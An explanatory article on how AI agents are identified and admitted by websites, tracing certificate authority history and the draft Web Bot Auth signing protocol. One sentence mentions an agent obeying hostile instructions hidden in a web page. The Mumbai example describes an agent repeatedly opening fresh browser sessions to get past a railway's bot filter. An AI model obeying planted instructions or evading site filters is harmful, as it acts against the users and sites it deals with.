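# Who decides which AI agents count as legitimate: identity standards, industry consortia and gatekeeping

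## What it means to verify an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as browsing or buying, on behalf of a person or organisation. Verifying an agent means establishing what it is and who is behind it before a website, shop or bank lets it proceed. Websites, payment networks and governments are building ways to do this, and most of the people drafting the rules work for companies that run agents, carry their traffic or process their payments.

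Suppose a woman runs an open-source agent on her own laptop and asks it to compare fares and buy a train ticket. One such agent is Goose, which the payments company Block designed to run locally, as a Block engineer explains in Cloudflare's *The age of agents*. The woman is the agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs an agent and answers for its traffic. Hers is an independent agent, meaning one that an individual, researcher, non-profit or small firm runs, often from open-source code and on their own machine. Nobody had to approve the installation, but buying the ticket may require someone else's approval.

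If the AI model runs on its supplier's servers, the supplier can decline the task. Many fare-comparison sites pay a network company to filter their traffic, and the filter can block her agent before its request reaches the site. A site that receives the request may still refuse it under its own policy. Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licence, according to a Verge report excerpted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). The railway sets the terms of its customer accounts and can forbid her to give her password to software. Her bank then has to accept the payment. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab have confirmed that they keep agents out of customers' accounts.

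Business Standard's *The Tatkal test for AI agent Instinct* (2026) describes how a reporter in Mumbai used an AI agent to buy a train ticket in September 2026. He gave the agent, called Instinct, his login for IRCTC, which sells Indian Railways tickets online, and told it to buy a short-notice seat the moment sales opened at 10 am. IRCTC's bot filter, which blocks roughly 46% of incoming traffic as suspected machines, rejected the agent 30 times across 22 browser sessions. The page loaded after 11 minutes. The agent found a train with 12 berths left and generated a payment code, the reporter entered his own PIN, and he had a ticket 21 minutes after sales opened. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone had verified the agent by the time one of its attempts got through.

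### Five questions in one word

People who build verification schemes talk about admitting "legitimate" agents, a word that combines five separate questions: which software the agent is, who operates it, whom it acts for, what that person has authorised, and whether it behaves well.

Even if the railway knew for certain that its visitor was a copy of Goose, it wouldn't know who was running it or whether they had changed it, because thousands of people can run copies and anyone can edit the code. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the trained model from the configured agent (the model plus its instructions and tools) and from the process running at a given moment. Two deployments of one model share an identity at the first level but may act quite differently. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed identity standard, also defines the model and the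 running instance separately. In practice, a website can usually identify a visiting program only by a line of text the program sends to name itself, which anyone can fake and some agents leave out. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use to act against Muse, Meta's shopping agent, because there was no program name to list in robots.txt, the file where site owners state what automated visitors should avoid.

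Identifying an agent's software does not establish who operates it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses the term "thin" identity for tying each action to a human who can answer for it, and compares this to the checks banks use to identify their customers. It distinguishes thin identity from "thick" identity, the much harder task of telling agents apart when they can copy themselves, split and merge. Thin identity is probably enough for buying a train ticket, because the railway mostly wants someone to bill or ban.

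The operator may not be the customer, though. Meta operates Muse, so proof that a request came from Meta doesn't show which of Meta's users wants the seat. On the laptop, the operator and the customer are the same person, but she has no well-known company's name to present. Verification is harder still when an agent uses its user's password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, contrasts impersonation, where the agent logs in as the user and the site has almost no way to tell them apart, with delegation, where the access token names both the user and the agent. The Mumbai reporter's agent was impersonating him, so IRCTC had a valid login but no proof that the software using it worked for the account's owner rather than a thief.

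Even a token naming both of them would not settle what she authorised. Her instruction, "buy a train ticket", leaves open whether she would accept a non-refundable one at five in the morning. South points out that clicking a button grants permission fairly clearly, whereas an agent has to interpret a sentence. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats identity (who acts for whom) and delegation (how much authority passes to the agent) as two records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that are "positively scoped, time-limited, and non-transferable by the agent". For the laptop, such a credential might cover one ticket on one route, under £60, before Friday.

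An agent can satisfy all of that and still behave badly, by repeating its fare search every second or obeying hostile instructions hidden in a web page. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, a credential that shows what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a separate reliability document for a similar reason.

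A site can still refuse an agent when all five answers are good. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse before blocking the assistant, so it knew whose agent it was. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Bishop places the dispute within a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

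### Keys, issuers and relying parties

Most of the new schemes rest on digital signatures. Her laptop generates two linked numbers. The private key stays secret on the machine, and she publishes the public key. To sign a request, the agent runs the request and the private key through a formula that yields a short value, and sends this value along with the request. The railway's server then runs a matching formula:

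Verify(public key, request, signature) → valid or invalid

Verification fails if even one character of the request is changed or if the request is signed with a different private key. The method depends on nobody being able to derive the private key from the public key in a practical amount of time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a signature as a mark that only the key's holder can make and anyone can check. It cautions that when a company signs a record of what its agents did, the signature commits the company to the record but does not prove that the events took place. A signature also doesn't reveal that a key has been stolen, because the thief's signatures are as valid as the owner's.

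A bigger problem is that anyone can make a key pair in an instant, and a ticket tout can make ten thousand. A signature alone shows that today's visitor holds the same key as yesterday's, but not who the visitor is. Google's A2A protocol for communication between agents has this problem. Operators can sign the "agent card" that describes their agent, but no third party vouches for its contents, so Otsuka and colleagues warn that a malicious operator can publish any card it likes.

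An issuer fills the gap by signing a credential, a statement about an agent or its operator that others can verify, such as "this public key belongs to this person until June". The issuer also sets the conditions for getting one, which might be a passport check, a company registration number, a fee or an audit. The cryptography works whether or not the issuer is a company. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a design in which the human owner issues the credential that lets the agent act for a fixed period, and can revoke it early. So the woman with the laptop could sign her own statement that the agent works for her, but the railway has no reason to recognise her key. It will recognise a few well-known issuers, which gives them their power.

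The railway is the relying party, the organization that decides whether to accept a credential. Its server checks that the signature is valid, that the railway trusts the issuer, and that the credential hasn't expired or been withdrawn by the issuer. The railway then applies its own policy, which can be to admit the agent, slow it down, charge it or turn it away. Many sites will want to skip this work and use an allowlist, a list of agents they admit by default. Whoever maintains a popular allowlist in effect decides which agents get into every site that uses it.

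Little of this infrastructure exists for agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) found no digital identity framework in force anywhere that covers them, although people can already carry mobile driving licences that a checker can verify without contacting the issuer. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities and 45.6% ran them on shared access keys.

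### Why sites want verification and why critics fear it

Some bots do abuse the sites they visit. *Most-targeted travel sites face stolen-card tests at 17.6% rate, HUMAN finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports on criminals trying out stolen card numbers at the checkout, and also finds that scraping, the automated copying of pages, made up nearly 48% of traffic to listings. HUMAN sells bot detection and the card figure covers the worst-hit sites, so neither number describes an average travel site. Harmless bots cost money too. Galilee, Papper and Galloni, writing for the network company Cloudflare in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, count billions of requests from well-behaved bots for pages that had not changed.

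JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said it was unsafe for agents to move money by using shared logins and reading the screen, and warned that customers who hand over their credentials may be liable for the results. His remarks appear in InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget article.

Verification could also help agents. In the Engadget article *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, Parvez (2026) lists being mistaken for a scraper among the reasons agents are blocked, along with security measures and deliberate bans. Muse ran into checks even at Walmart, a Meta partner, though Walmart said it had not built them to stop Muse. A recognised signature might have avoided the problem for both companies. Block's engineer makes the same case for Goose, arguing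 that sites could trust it while it stayed open source and local.

Critics mostly accept the signatures but object to who will judge them. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, calls signing each request the right long-term tool but objects that Cloudflare's version makes Cloudflare the arbiter. Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, similarly questions whether one company should keep an index of approved agents. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* warns that large AI firms will buy access while researchers and start-ups lose it. These critics are describing gatekeeping, the use of control over recognition or access to decide who may take part in a market.

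Outsiders cannot easily separate a company's motives for banning agents. United Airlines banned unauthorised agents in November 2026, citing exposed credentials, unintended purchases and federal rules on luggage declarations. In Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026), which reproduces a CBS News report, the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt suggests a commercial motive, saying United does not want another intermediary between it and its passengers, or the cost of automated searches. Both explanations can be true, but better credentials would address only the concerns United cited.

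### Who makes the rules

Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, names eight organisations working on AI standards and says the list is incomplete. These organisations reach decisions in very different ways.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where a working group is drafting the request-signing protocol Web Bot Auth, has no formal membership or votes, and anyone can join a mailing list. Chairs judge whether a group has reached "rough consensus", a steering group approves the text, and a participant who objects can appeal up to the Internet Architecture Board. Taking part is free, but the process is slow, which favours people whose employers pay for their time. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains web standards, charges member organisations a fee, though it publishes drafts for public comment and has a council to rule on formal objections.

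An industry consortium is a membership body in which companies jointly write and maintain technical standards. Companies that pay for top-tier membership commonly get board seats, while smaller members share a few or have none, and outsiders may not see a specification until it is finished. When a single company runs its own programme, its staff set the conditions, can change them at short notice, and are the only people who might hear complaints.

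Government agencies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish drafts, take comments from anyone and then decide the final text themselves. Private firms can usually ignore the result unless a law or contract makes it binding. NIST's February 2026 concept paper on agent identity names five focus areas but, according to Otsuka and colleagues, gives no implementation guidance. Companies can bring their own drafts to such agencies, which raises the risk of regulatory capture, where public rules favour the industry they govern over the public.

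Courts settle disputes between parties who can afford to bring them, rather than writing formats. A judge gives reasons for a ruling, and a higher court can reverse it, as a US appeals court did in August 2026 when it lifted an order against Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agent Amazon wants off its site.

Some bodies fit none of these types. The National Payments Corporation of India, for example, is building a Unified Agent Protocol to verify agents, and it also runs the payment network the Mumbai reporter used to buy his ticket.

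Such different arrangements can be compared by asking who writes the technical format, who issues the credentials or keeps the list, who enforces acceptance, and who hears appeals. The people who write the format may have little power over access, though it is easy to focus on their work because it is public and documented. Another IETF group, for example, is writing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, but Flanagan notes that it does not attempt to enforce those preferences. Similarly, an appeal at the IETF concerns the text of a standard and will not get an agent past a railway's filter.

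In Mumbai, the agent had no format for proving whom it worked for. IRCTC enforced the filter's rules in place of a list. Nobody heard an appeal, and IRCTC did not answer the newspaper's questions. The agent could only open a fresh browser every 30 seconds and try again, much as a rogue booking bot does.

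## Website certificates: how browser makers came to decide whom the web trusts

When the woman with the laptop opens the railway's website in an ordinary browser, the check runs the other way, with her browser verifying the site. Browsers have done this since the mid-1990s, using credentials called certificates. This is the longest-running case of private companies deciding which unknown parties on the internet to treat as genuine, and most of the arguments now starting over agents have already taken place over certificates.

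### The chain from root to site

A site certificate ties a domain name to a public key, and a certificate authority (CA) signs it. No browser can know every key that every CA uses, so it comes with a short list of root certificates, each holding the public key of a CA that the browser's maker trusts. A CA keeps its root private key offline and uses it mainly to sign intermediate certificates, whose keys do the daily work of signing site certificates. The railway's server sends its own certificate and the intermediate together, and the browser works back to a root it already holds:

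Verify(intermediate's public key, site certificate, signature) → valid

Verify(root's public key, intermediate certificate, signature) → valid

The browser also checks that neither certificate has expired, that the domain matches the one in the address bar, and that the server holds the matching private key. If any step fails, the woman sees a full-page warning instead of the timetable.

Any CA that chains to a listed root can normally issue a certificate for any domain, so one careless CA can endanger any site. Browsers can also accept certificates from an unlisted CA if a listed one has signed its key, an arrangement called cross-signing.

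The certificate format, X.509, is rarely disputed. It comes from the International Telecommunication Union, and the IETF maintains the internet version. A certificate authority (CA) needs a place on the lists controlled by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Each company decides which CAs its software trusts through a process called a root programme. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) reserves Google's right to act "at its sole discretion". CAs must pass a full audit every year, report their own mistakes in public and normally answer Google's questions within 14 days. Google Chrome's *CABF F2F 64 Chrome Browser Update* (2025) records that all the CAs on Google's list acknowledged a new version of the policy when Google asked them to in February 2025.

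CAs and browser makers also write shared minimum rules, the Baseline Requirements, in a consortium called the CA/Browser Forum. A change needs the support of two-thirds of the CAs that vote and more than half of the browser makers, so formally each side can block the other.

### The vote that Apple overrode

In the summer of 2019 Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398. The argument was that a certificate records what was true on the day a CA issued it. If the domain changes hands a month later, the previous owner still holds a working certificate for it. The CA can revoke the certificate, but revocation only helps if browsers find out, and checking each certificate with the CA is slow, leaks browsing habits and often fails. Browsers can enforce an expiry date without contacting the CA. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), which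 set out the proposal, also pointed to a loophole that let a CA reuse an 825-day-old check to issue a new 825-day certificate, so a mistake could persist for four and a half years.

CAs had to consider their customers. Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, explained Entrust Datacard's no vote by calling the security issues hypothetical and complaining that nobody had provided a comprehensive analysis. He also cited a poll by the CA DigiCert in which 81% of responding customers opposed the change and 70% replaced their certificates without any automation. Sleevi (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, had interpreted such polls as showing "how dysfunctional many enterprise customers remain".

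The CAs voted the proposal down, with 11 in favour, 20 against and 2 abstaining, although all seven browser makers that voted supported it. A first attempt to introduce one-year certificates had failed in 2017, when the browser makers split two against two and Let's Encrypt was the only CA in support, according to Helme's *Ballot SC22*.

Five months later Apple imposed the limit anyway. Clint Wilson, who had recently joined Apple's root programme from DigiCert, told the Forum's meeting in Bratislava that Apple would enforce a 398-day limit through its own programme for certificates issued from 1 September 2020. The CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020) also record Google's support. Coclin (2020), in *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*, passed on a clarification that Apple would treat issuing a longer certificate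 as a policy violation, for which it could remove the CA from its programme. Some members had assumed that Apple's devices would just reject such certificates. Writing for DigiCert in *One Year Public Trust SSL Certificates* (2020), Coclin said Apple had acted "unilaterally". In July 2020 the Forum adopted the 398-day limit into its own rules through a ballot titled "Browser Alignment".

Apple could do this without a dominant browser because sites need their certificates to work in every major browser, and few shops would accept an error page for every Safari user. The strictest root programme therefore, in effect, sets the rule for all browsers.

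By 2025 the CAs had stopped resisting. Wilson proposed cutting the limit on certificate lifetimes to 47 days in stages, and Google, Mozilla and the CA Sectigo endorsed the proposal. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 CAs in favour, none against and 5 abstaining, and all four browser makers voted yes. At least six CAs that had opposed the 2019 ballot, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, supported this much stricter one, and Entrust moved from voting no to abstaining.

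The security case for shorter certificate lives had grown somewhat, because they would also make it easier to replace every certificate quickly if someone found a weakness in the underlying cryptography. By then CAs had automation to sell, too, and Sectigo's *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates to 47 day maximum* promotes the company's own renewal products alongside the news. And every CA knew what had followed the last no vote. It's unclear from the count which of these mattered most, but after 2020 a 25–0 result is weak evidence that CAs were free to refuse. Since March 2026, SSL.com, another CA, has issued certificates that last 198 days, and its *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* gives the remaining steps as 100 days from March 2027 and 47 from March 2029.

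### DigiNotar and the case for removing an issuer

Root programmes got this power partly because CAs failed badly. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates for ordinary websites and for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the break-in there for the security firm Fox-IT. An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and thought it had contained the problem.

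It had missed one for Google's domains. Attackers used that certificate to impersonate Google until a copy appeared in public on 28 August. The people they deceived had no way of noticing, and the attackers probably read their traffic and possibly collected their passwords. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and counted 298,140 network addresses from which browsers had encountered the Google certificate, 95% of them in Iran. That count is only a rough guide to the number of people, since several can share an address and one person can use many.

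Mozilla removed DigiNotar within days. *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (Mozilla, 2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had not told Mozilla about the fraud, even though some of the certificates were for Mozilla's own add-ons site; nobody knew how many false certificates existed; and people had reported seeing them in use. Fox-IT later found that the intruder had controlled all eight CA servers and tampered with the logs stored on them, which supports the decision. Besides deleting the root from Firefox, Mozilla had to add an explicit block, because another CA's cross-signature could have made the certificates valid again (Mozilla, 2011).

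The Dutch government's security team had advised that the attacker had not reached the certificates DigiNotar issued for public services, so the government had asked Mozilla to keep trusting them. Mozilla agreed. The government then audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurance, so Mozilla ended the exemption. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes the disruption to public services. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

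A reader, Ken Dawber, commented under Mozilla's announcement that one organisation had acted as "judge, jury and executioner" and that innocent customers were suffering as a result. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser. Veditz seems right about Mozilla's rights, but his reply was less comforting for website owners, who need their sites to work in every browser and can't choose which one visitors use.

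### Certificate transparency

DigiNotar's false certificate stayed hidden because only the CA had a record of what it issued, and the intruder could edit that record. Google engineers responded by designing a system of public logs called certificate transparency. The IETF published the design as an experimental standard in 2013. Before issuing a certificate, a CA sends a near-final version to one or more logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the entry within about a day. Chrome and Safari reject new public certificates that lack enough timestamps from logs they recognise.

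The logs are designed so that their operators cannot alter past entries undetected. The log software computes a hash of each certificate, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the certificate changes. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single value remains, which the operator signs. Altering or deleting an old entry would change this value, and outsiders who saved an earlier value can detect that. To prove that a certificate is among *n* entries, the operator needs to supply only about log₂ *n* fingerprints, or around 30 for a billion certificates.

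Logging lets the owner of a domain, a rival CA or a researcher find a false certificate, though it doesn't stop a CA from issuing one. In 2015, the security company Symantec reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) describes finding several more with the logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164.

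### Symantec and Entrust

In January 2015 Symantec's brands accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates, so removing it would hurt far more sites than removing DigiNotar had. On 19 January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, reported about 270 suspicious certificates he had found in the logs. Symantec confirmed that 127 were its own, issued by a Korean partner, CrossCert. In its answers to Mozilla's questions, Symantec (2017) conceded that partners had broken its procedures and said it would end the partner programme.

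On 23 March, Google put the number of affected certificates at "at least 30,000" and proposed that Chrome phase out trust in all of Symantec's existing ones. New certificates would have to expire within nine months, and for at least a year Chrome would stop displaying the verified company names of Symantec's customers. Symantec called the accusation "exaggerated and misleading" and said the true figure was 127, according to iTnews' *Symantec slams Google's TLS cert penalty measures*. The figures seem to differ because Symantec counted certificates with visible faults, while Google counted those that outside firms had issued without proper supervision. Google's figure is therefore a fair measure of how many certificates Symantec could no longer vouch for, but it doesn't measure harm well.

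Mozilla ran its own inquiry in public, and Symantec's replies made some difference. After Symantec commented, Markham (2017), in *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*, removed three issues from Mozilla's list for lack of evidence. In May Markham invited anyone on the mailing list to propose further measures if they explained why these were "necessary and proportionate". By late July Google had moved its dates back, and Markham asked the list whether Mozilla should accept the new dates or act sooner.

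The final plan was harsher than the original in one way, because it ended trust in Symantec's old systems entirely. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome 66, due in April 2018, would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and Chrome 70, due that October, would reject all the rest from the old systems. Symantec could have continued through an independently run partner, but it sold the business to DigiCert.

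In spring 2024 Entrust found that it had left a required link out of more than 26,000 certificates. It missed the Forum's deadline for revoking them because meeting it would have hurt its customers. The case involved no intruder and no known victim. In May Mozilla published a list of Entrust's past incidents and asked for a written answer, which Entrust supplied in June. On 27 June Google, citing six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve, announced that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 31 October, a date it later moved to 11 November. Mozilla set its cut-off at 30 November. Entrust's existing certificates kept working until they expired, and backdating new ones would not have evaded the cut-off, which depended on log timestamps. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in early 2025.

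In all three cases the browser makers had solid evidence, most of it public, and in the later two the CA had months to answer. No independent judge heard any of the cases. The root programme that made the accusation also weighed the reply and chose the penalty, and a CA could only ask the same staff to reconsider or go to an ordinary court. Transparency also varied between companies. Google noted in 2017 that neither Apple nor Microsoft announced changes in trust before making them.

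I wouldn't call the Entrust decision arbitrary — 

the incident reports were there for anyone to read, but no published rule fixes how many missed deadlines cost a CA its place.

Each removal also moved customers to the remaining CAs. Google has run one of its own, Google Trust Services, since 2017, so it sets conditions for its competitors. There is little sign that it has spared its own CA, which has also had to change its products to meet Chrome's rules. Small breaches now lead to public reports too. The Spanish CA Firmaprofesional (2026) reported that Google told it in July 2026 that some of its intermediate certificates broke a rule on permitted uses. A Let's Encrypt engineer posting as aaron (2026) reported his own organisation for leaving a required sentence out of a policy document.

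### Two non-profit issuers

CAcert, a volunteer organisation that began in Australia in 2003, wanted to issue free certificates. Its volunteers met applicants in person, checked their identity documents and awarded them points. People with enough points could have their names in their certificates. This was arguably a better identity check than the email exchange many commercial CAs used to confirm control of a domain.

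CAcert asked Mozilla to include its root certificate in 2003, before Mozilla had a written policy on inclusion. The policy Mozilla then adopted required an independent audit. CAcert withdrew its request in 2007 to prepare for one, but the audit stopped in 2009, unfinished. Some Linux distributions had decided for themselves to include the root, though Debian dropped it in 2014. Because the major browsers did not include it, most visitors to a site with a CAcert certificate saw a warning page, which is worse for a shop than having no certificate.

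Let's Encrypt had the same aim and much better connections. People from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group) and the University of Michigan founded its parent non-profit in 2013, and Cisco and Akamai were early sponsors. In October 2015 an established CA, IdenTrust, cross-signed Let's Encrypt's intermediate certificates, so existing browsers accepted them at once. The major root programmes did not all trust Let's Encrypt's own root directly until 2018. Without the cross-signature, it could hardly have served the public for those nearly three years.

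Let's Encrypt passed the standard audits and kept costs down by automating the domain check. A program on the applicant's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random value. The program puts that value at an agreed place on the website or in the domain's public records. If Let's Encrypt finds it there, the applicant controls the domain, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate within seconds. Nobody checks who the applicant is or whether the site is honest, so a fraudulent shop can get a valid certificate as easily as a legitimate one.

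CAcert was stopped partly by a real security requirement. A CA that can issue certificates for any domain has to protect its root key and be able to show what it has signed, and CAcert's scattered volunteers struggled to document this. There were also financial obstacles, including the cost of accredited auditors, secure hardware, guarded premises and paid staff. The security and financial obstacles are hard to separate, because Google accepts audit reports only from approved kinds of auditor, whose fees a small group may be unable to pay. An audit also doesn't guarantee much, since DigiNotar had passed its audits before it was hacked.

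Let's Encrypt reported in February 2020 that it served nearly 192 million websites with 13 staff and about $3.35 million a year. Serving websites at this scale was fairly cheap once the fixed costs were covered. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from roughly 40% in late 2015 to 58% in mid-2017 and 81% by early 2020. Let's Encrypt was only partly responsible for this growth. Google had begun to favour encrypted sites in search results, Cloudflare was giving certificates to its customers, and Chrome started to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" in 2018. But Google's changes would have been much harder on small sites if they had still needed to pay for every certificate and spend an afternoon setting it up.

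In 2015, Let's Encrypt needed only an incumbent CA willing to cross-sign it. A newcomer today would also need Google's express approval, because CAs on Chrome's list may not cross-sign an outside CA without it. Google enforces this rule even between established companies. In August 2026 it told a Japanese CA that one of its cross-certificates had brought another firm's intermediates into Chrome's trust without permission, according to SECOM (2026). The rule has a sound purpose, since a careless cross-signature lets in an issuer that nobody at Google has examined.

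### Paying for a verified name

Since 2007, CAs have also sold extended validation (EV) certificates, which they issue after checking that a company legally exists and that the applicant represents it. Browsers used to display the company's name in green beside the address, and CAs marketed this as a sign that customers could trust the business.

In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The well-known payments company of that name is registered in Delaware, and American states keep separate company registers. Carroll paid $100 for the registration and $77 for an EV certificate, and the work took him less than an hour. Safari then showed visitors to his site the words "Stripe, Inc" and hid the domain name, the only thing that could have distinguished the two companies. The CA had made no mistake, since Carroll had met the requirements.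 It later revoked the certificate anyway, although he had harmed nobody.

Google's researchers removed the company name from the address bar for some Chrome users and found no meaningful change in how they behaved. Chrome and Firefox moved the name out of the address bar in autumn 2019. Certificate authorities had set the price of extended validation certificates, but the certificates' value depended on a display that browser makers controlled. An agent credential that carries only its operator's legal name would also have the problem Carroll demonstrated, that different companies can share a name. It would need to include at least a registration number and a country.

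### A state that overrules the browsers

The European Union has tried to limit the browser makers' discretion by law. Article 45 of its revised eIDAS regulation on electronic identity, in force since May 2024, requires browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates and to display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way. These certificates come from CAs that national authorities supervise. Supporters could point out that a few mostly American companies were deciding whether a European CA could do business, and had just removed the display of owners' identities that such certificates relied on.

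Several hundred security researchers opposed the draft in an open letter in November 2023. They feared that any member state could get a CA into every browser and use it to intercept traffic, and that browser makers would be unable to remove it. The DigiNotar case was a good precedent, since the Dutch government had vouched for certificates and had to withdraw that assurance within days. Lawmakers added a recital that leaves browser makers free to choose how they secure and encrypt connections. A browser could therefore encrypt the connection with a certificate trusted under its maker's own rules and use the qualified certificate only for the owner's name.

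Unlike root programmes, the regulation also gives CAs an outside body to hear their case. A browser maker with well-founded concerns about a breach may take precautions against a qualified certificate, but it has to notify the European Commission, the national supervisor and the CA in writing. The supervisor then investigates and, if it decides that the certificate should keep its status, asks the browser maker to lift the measures. Whether this makes users safer depends on how good the supervisor is and how quickly it acts during an attack.

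### Servers, clients and the limits of the comparison

All of these certificates identify servers, but an agent visiting a website is a client. Checking clients changes who holds the power, because a browser checks sites for its user, who can switch browsers if she dislikes the maker's choices, while a visitor cannot replace the software a site uses to check visitors.

Google ran into this difference in 2023, when four of its engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity. A website could ask a visitor's browser for proof that it was running on a genuine, unmodified device. The browser would pass the request to an "attester", probably the maker of the operating system, which would examine the device and sign a verdict for the site to check. The engineers wanted to help sites detect fake advertising views, automated accounts and cheating in games. Mozilla and the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi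 browsers objected that sites would end up admitting only software approved by a few large companies. A person who had modified her own computer or used an unusual browser could fail the test despite having done nothing wrong.

Google's engineers had foreseen some of this and suggested that browsers withhold the verdict at random in a small share of cases, so that sites could not require it. Critics doubted that this safeguard would withstand pressure from sites, and Google dropped the proposal in November 2023. The idea persisted in a related system that Apple had released in 2022, which attracted far less protest. Apple's devices obtain anonymous tokens showing that they are genuine, and Cloudflare and its competitor Fastly had agreed to accept them.

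Website certificates could in principle identify clients as well as servers. The encryption protocol allows either side to present one, and many CAs used to mark the same certificate as valid for both roles, so a company's server could use it to identify itself when contacting another server. Google is ending this by requiring that certificates issued from 15 March 2027 under any root on Chrome's list identify only servers. The deadline was 15 June 2026 until Google postponed it early that year, as Callan and Soroko (2026) explain on their podcast about certificates. They add that a Chrome requirement has "the same power" as a Forum rule, because every CA ends up complying.

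CAs began to adapt well before the deadline. Google's CA started rejecting most requests for client use in November 2025, under the timetable in Google Trust Services' *Client Authentication Certificates (clientAuth) Deprecation* (2025). In the forum thread *Certificates with single EKU*, a Let's Encrypt representative told people who relied on client certificates to start switching to alternatives and mentioned private issuers as an option. Google's reason is that Chrome uses its list only to check websites, and that a root serving several purposes is harder to change safely. This is reasonable engineering, but it also prevents an independent operator from identifying an agent in the simplest way, by reusing the free certificate for her own domain.

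A CA may still issue client certificates from a root outside Chrome's list, but websites have no common list of such roots. Chrome passes a client's certificate to the server, which applies its owner's policy. A railway that wants to check agents this way has to decide which issuers to trust, or pay someone who has already done so.

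## Web Bot Auth: writing an identity standard for agents at the IETF

Web Bot Auth avoids the problem of choosing issuers by having none. An operator needs no one's approval to publish a public key at a web address she controls. Her agent signs its requests with the matching private key, and any website can use the public key to check the signatures. The address identifies the agent, so a site can log, slow down, admit or block its requests.

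*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the version that the IETF's working group adopted on 1 September 2026. It is still a draft and may change. Thibault Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Sandor Major works for Google, which runs its own crawlers and agents.

Web Bot Auth is meant to replace weaker ways of identifying bots. Sites now rely on the line of text in which a program names itself, which is easy to fake, and on the network (IP) address a bot comes from. Addresses are harder to fake, but a bot on rented cloud servers shares them with other customers. A bot's operator could also agree on a secret with each site in advance, but this works only for a few partners, not for the whole web.

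### One signed request

Suppose the woman with the laptop owns a domain, her-agent.example, and wants fares from railway.example. Her agent generates a key pair and keeps the private key. She puts the public key in a small file, called a key directory, at a fixed path on her domain so that any site can find it. A hash of the public key serves as the key's ID, like the fingerprints in the certificate logs.

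At 10:00 the agent prepares to ask for the fares page. It first assembles a short text to sign:

| What the agent signs | Value in this example |
|---|---|
| Site it is contacting | railway.example |
| Where its keys are | her-agent.example |
| Time of signing | 10:00:00 |
| Time of expiry | 10:01:00 |
| Key ID | hash of her public key |
| Label for the protocol | web-bot-auth |

The agent signs this text with its private key. It then sends the request with three extra headers (lines of information attached to a web request). One contains the signature, another lists what the signature covers, and the third gives the directory's address, which the protocol calls the Signature-Agent URL.

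The railway's server reads that address and, if it has no stored keys for it, fetches the directory. It picks out the key with the matching ID and rebuilds the signed text from the request that actually arrived. If someone had redirected the request from another site, the rebuilt text would differ from the one the agent signed. The server then runs the check:

Verify(her public key, rebuilt text, signature) → valid

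If the result is valid and it isn't yet 10:01, the railway knows that the request was signed by someone holding a key that her-agent.example publishes. It stores the directory for next time and applies its own policy. If the fetch fails, Meunier and Major advise recording the request as "unverified" rather than "invalid", because a broken server isn't evidence of fraud.

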